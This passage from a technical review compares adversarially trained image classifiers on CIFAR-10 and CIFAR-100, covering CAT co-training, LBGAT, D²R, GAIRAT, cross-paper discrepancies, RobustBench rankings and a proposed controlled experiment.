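Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, trained two networks together with neither as the guide. (They are a different group from the one behind DYNAT.) Both networks train on attacked images. Each step works as follows:

1. Each network builds attacks against itself, using its own adversarial training method.
2. Each network also classifies the other's attacked images.
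3. Each network updates its weights using its own training loss and the KL divergence between its output and the other network's output on the same attacked image.

For a network $f$ with partner $g$, the loss is

$$\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'_f) \,\|\, g(x'_f)\big)$$

where $L_f$ is the network's usual loss and $x'_f$ is the image that attacks $f$. The partner's output counts as fixed. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the partner has most of the influence. Suppose $f$ gives cat, dog and truck the probabilities 0.348, 0.574 and 0.078 on an attacked photograph of a cat, and $g$ gives 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If $f$ uses plain adversarial training, its own loss contributes 0.05 × 1.055 = 0.05, and the KL term contributes 0.95 × 0.272 = 0.26. The true labels remain essential, because training collapses when $\alpha$ is 0.

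These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One network, plain adversarial training | 82.82% | 47.55% |
| One network, two kinds of attack | 82.09% | 48.06% |
| One network, ALP | 83.85% | 48.48% |
| One network, TRADES | 83.17% | 49.21% |
| Two networks, both TRADES | 81.94%, 82.13% | 50.30%, 50.14% |
| Two networks, TRADES and ALP | 83.91%, 84.75% | 51.02%, 50.85% |
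| Three networks, one for each method | 84.50%, 84.62%, 84.29% | 51.28%, 51.42%, 51.74% |

When two networks that differ only in their random starting weights train together, each gains about one point over a network trained alone with TRADES, though neither is designed to be weaker. That gain is larger than LBGAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which was 0.2 points with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.5 with $\alpha = 6$. Some of the benefit of a guide may therefore come simply from having a second network to learn from.

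Partners that train in different ways help more. Networks trained with plain adversarial training and with ALP gave different answers 19.0% of the time, compared with 21.1% for TRADES and ALP, and 22.5% for plain adversarial training and TRADES. After joint training, the pairs' accuracy under PGD-20 followed the same order, at 53.1%, 54.4% and 54.5%. This fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. But there were only three pairs, and under AutoAttack the pair that disagreed most was not the most accurate.

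A partner also reduces robust overfitting. When a ResNet-18 trained alone with ALP, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.48% at its best point to 42.62% at the end of training. With a TRADES partner, it fell only from 50.85% to 49.64%. This agrees with Lee and Chung's account that less confident targets reduce overfitting, since the partner's output is a set of probabilities.

The CAT paper includes one pair of networks of unequal size, a WRN-34-10 and a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 reached 51.72%, slightly more than with a partner of its own size. The paper compares this result with methods that distil a large model into a small one, so the comparison leaves out the large network's accuracy, which would have shown whether a small robust partner helps a large network.

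### What a second network costs

LBGAT's small guide adds only about 3% to the training time. A guide as large as the target would add about 9%, since the guide makes one pass for every eleven the target makes. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to prefer a small guide, although a larger one also needs more memory.

In CAT, each network needs its own attacks, so training a pair of equal networks takes at least twice as much computation as training one. The extra computation is less wasteful if both networks are useful afterwards. CAT also compares well with distillation from a large robust teacher, which has to be trained first. For the pair of unequal size, CAT took 2,516 seconds per pass through the data, while two distillation methods took 2,723 seconds, including the teacher's training.

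### Comparing results across papers

The table below collects results from several papers, all for a WRN-34-10 target. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No second network** | | | | |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.17% | 51.69% | 60.89% | 27.86% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
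| AWP | 85.57% | 53.90% | 60.38% | 28.86% |
| AWP with TRADES | 85.36% | 56.17% | – | – |
| **Guide or partner** | | | | |
| LBGAT, $\alpha = 0$ | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT, $\alpha = 6$ | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |
| LBGAT with AWP | – | – | 62.99% | 31.20% |
| DYNAT | 89.16% | 49.20% | 67.25% | – |
| DYNAT with AWP, TRADES and its own attack | 86.21% | 55.30% | 58.87% | 29.70% |
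| D²R | 85.68% | 54.65% | 61.72% | 29.61% |
| AdaGAT (square-root version) | – | 53.87% | – | 27.79% |
| CAT (better of the two networks) | 86.51% | 54.20% | – | – |
| CAT with AWP | 87.01% | 56.61% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, AWP with TRADES is more robust than every method with a small guide. Only CAT with AWP is more robust, by 0.44 points, and CAT's second network is as large as its first. The evidence for small guides is stronger on CIFAR-100, where LBGAT with AWP is 2.3 points more robust than AWP alone and 2.6 points more accurate on clean images.

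### Two baselines called LBGAT

Liu and colleagues report a robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for LBGAT of 27.16% in the AdaGAT paper and 29.33% in the D²R paper. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists both figures under LBGAT, with clean accuracies of 70.25% and 60.64%. These results are very close to those Cui and colleagues reported for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 6$, so Liu and colleagues apparently used different settings of the TRADES term in the two papers.

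AdaGAT's best result on CIFAR-100, 27.79%, is 0.63 points above its own baseline but 1.54 points below D²R's. It is also slightly below the 27.86% that the D²R paper gives for plain adversarial training, which the AdaGAT paper leaves out of its CIFAR-100 comparison. How good the result is depends on the missing clean accuracy. AdaGAT improves on LBGAT if its target still classifies about 70% of clean images correctly, but LBGAT with $\alpha = 6$ is better if the figure is closer to 60%.

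The D²R paper uses LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$ as its baseline on CIFAR-10 and with $\alpha = 6$ on CIFAR-100. This makes D²R seem to gain 2.4 points of robustness and lose 2.5 of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and to improve both slightly on CIFAR-100. With the settings reversed, D²R would gain 1.5 points of robustness and 3.7 of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it would gain 2.5 points of robustness and lose 8.5 of clean accuracy.

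A fairer comparison interpolates linearly between LBGAT's results at its two settings to estimate its robust accuracy at D²R's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this estimate is 52.97%, while D²R reaches 54.65%, a gain of 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100 the gain is 0.5 points. D²R therefore seems to improve on LBGAT, though LBGAT with $\alpha$ between 0 and 6 might do better than the interpolated estimate.

PGD figures differ even more between papers. For LBGAT on CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues report 57.55% accuracy under PGD-20, and Liu and colleagues report 54.66%. Both give the same clean accuracy, 88.22%, so they probably tested the same released model. Cui and colleagues used a small step size of 0.003, and the gap of 2.9 points may arise because Liu and colleagues used a different one.

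### How GAIRAT's robustness disappears

GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD-20 of all the methods in the DYNAT paper's main comparison on CIFAR-10, and the lowest under AutoAttack:

| Method | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 59.54% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| MART | 58.56% | 54.58% | 51.10% |
| AWP | 58.13% | 56.03% | 53.90% |
| Plain adversarial training | 55.08% | 53.91% | 51.69% |

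The C&W attack is designed to push a wrong class's logit above the true class's, whereas PGD is designed only to raise the cross-entropy. GAIRAT loses 14 of its 19 points when C&W replaces PGD, so most of its apparent robustness came from the loss used in the attack. MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified images, also falls from above AWP to below plain adversarial training.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. In the SDM paper, Liu and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with an attack that first lowers the true class's probability and then raises that of the likeliest wrong class. Across four defences and two datasets, this raised the share of successful attacks by 0.25 to 0.54 percentage points, or 0.41 on average. A slightly better attack could therefore reverse small differences between defences, such as D²R's 0.28-point lead over its baseline on CIFAR-100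 and LBGAT's lead of about 0.2 points over TRADES with $\alpha = 0$ on both CIFAR datasets.

### Differences that may be chance

None of the guided methods has a reported standard deviation over several training runs. Cui and colleagues averaged their black-box results over two independently trained models, but reported only single figures for AutoAttack.

Even with no variation between runs, a test set of 10,000 images limits the precision. If exactly one of two models is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ test images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

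$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With $d = 10\%$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is 0.32 points. A difference should be at least about twice as large, 0.63 points, before one takes it seriously. Retraining from different random weights would add further variation.

By this standard, D²R's gain of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and LBGAT's gain of 2.5 points over TRADES on CIFAR-100 are probably real. AdaGAT's gain of 0.63 points on CIFAR-100 is borderline, and D²R's gain of 0.28 points on CIFAR-100 could easily be due to chance.

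### The distance to the best classifiers

As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. LBGAT's WRN-34-10 is in 68th place with 52.86%, and DYNAT, D²R and AdaGAT are not on the list. Other entries give a rough idea of where the difference of 21 points comes from:

| Model | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LBGAT, WRN-34-10 | None | 52.86% |
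| Best WRN-34-10 without extra images | None | 58.04% |
| Best WRN-28-10 with synthetic images | 20 million | 67.73% |
| Leader, WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for about 5 points. Synthetic images from generative models add almost 10 more, even though the WRN-28-10 is slightly smaller than LBGAT's target. The last 6 points come from a much larger network and more images. Uesato's and Carmon's groups had already found in 2019 that extra images help a great deal, and since then data have contributed far more than guides.

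On CIFAR-100, the top-ranked model, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, reaches 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. LBGAT with AWP ranks 19th with 31.20%. It is still fairly competitive among models of its size trained without extra images, the best of which reaches 32.52%.

The leaderboard also contains a useful comparison for HAT, the method that uses a normally trained helper to correct the robust model. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used the same kinds of network and the same number of synthetic images, one million, without a helper:

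| Dataset and network | Without helper, clean / robust | HAT, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 86.86% / 57.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.75% | 88.16% / 60.97% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 56.87% / 28.50% | 61.50% / 28.88% |

HAT has 0.8 to 4.6 points more clean accuracy but at most 0.4 points more robustness. The two methods may differ in other training details, but the pattern is the same as for LBGAT with $\alpha = 0$: a clean model mainly helps a robust one stay accurate on clean images.

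Another way to get this benefit is to keep the clean model and combine its output with the robust model's at test time. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of a ResNet-152 and a robust WRN-70-16 has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the leading WRN-70-16 alone. The ensemble gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but it has to run both networks on every image.

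RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites attacks designed for particular defences, so that new methods don't succeed just because they suit AutoAttack. The second-place CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the leader's, but it ranks second because another attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

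Perfect robust accuracy is probably impossible at the usual attack limit of 8/255, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer matches its original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, 2024) estimates from a small trial that people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%. The best classifier reaches about 74%, which is about 16 points short of human performance.

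### An experiment that would isolate the guide

No published experiment changes only the guide while keeping everything else the same. One could do so with a WRN-34-10 target, a fixed attack and schedule, and these sources for the logits that the target learns to match:

- Fixed logits for each class, the same for every wrong class. This control has no guide and no information about which classes are similar.
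- A clean model's average logits for each class. Every photograph of a cat would get the same logits, with "dog" above "truck". This control includes the relations between classes but nothing about individual images.
- Guides that are a quarter of the target's size, the same size and four times as large. Each would come in a fixed and a learnable version, which separates size from learning.
- A quarter-size guide that trains on fewer images. This lowers its accuracy without pulling it towards the target.

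If the average logits worked as well as the guide does, the guide's benefit would come from information about which classes are similar, and a small table of numbers could replace it. If guides of all three sizes worked equally well, their weakness would not contribute to the benefit. If only the learnable guides helped, the benefit would depend mainly on how the guide adapts to the target.

Each version would need several values of $\alpha$, to compare whole curves of clean and robust accuracy, and several random starts. It would also need a separate set of validation images for choosing when to stop. Nine versions, three values of $\alpha$ and five starts make 135 training runs. At the speed Mi and colleagues measured, a run of 100 passes through the data takes about 23 hours, so eight machines like theirs could finish in roughly 16 days, or somewhat longer with the largest guides.
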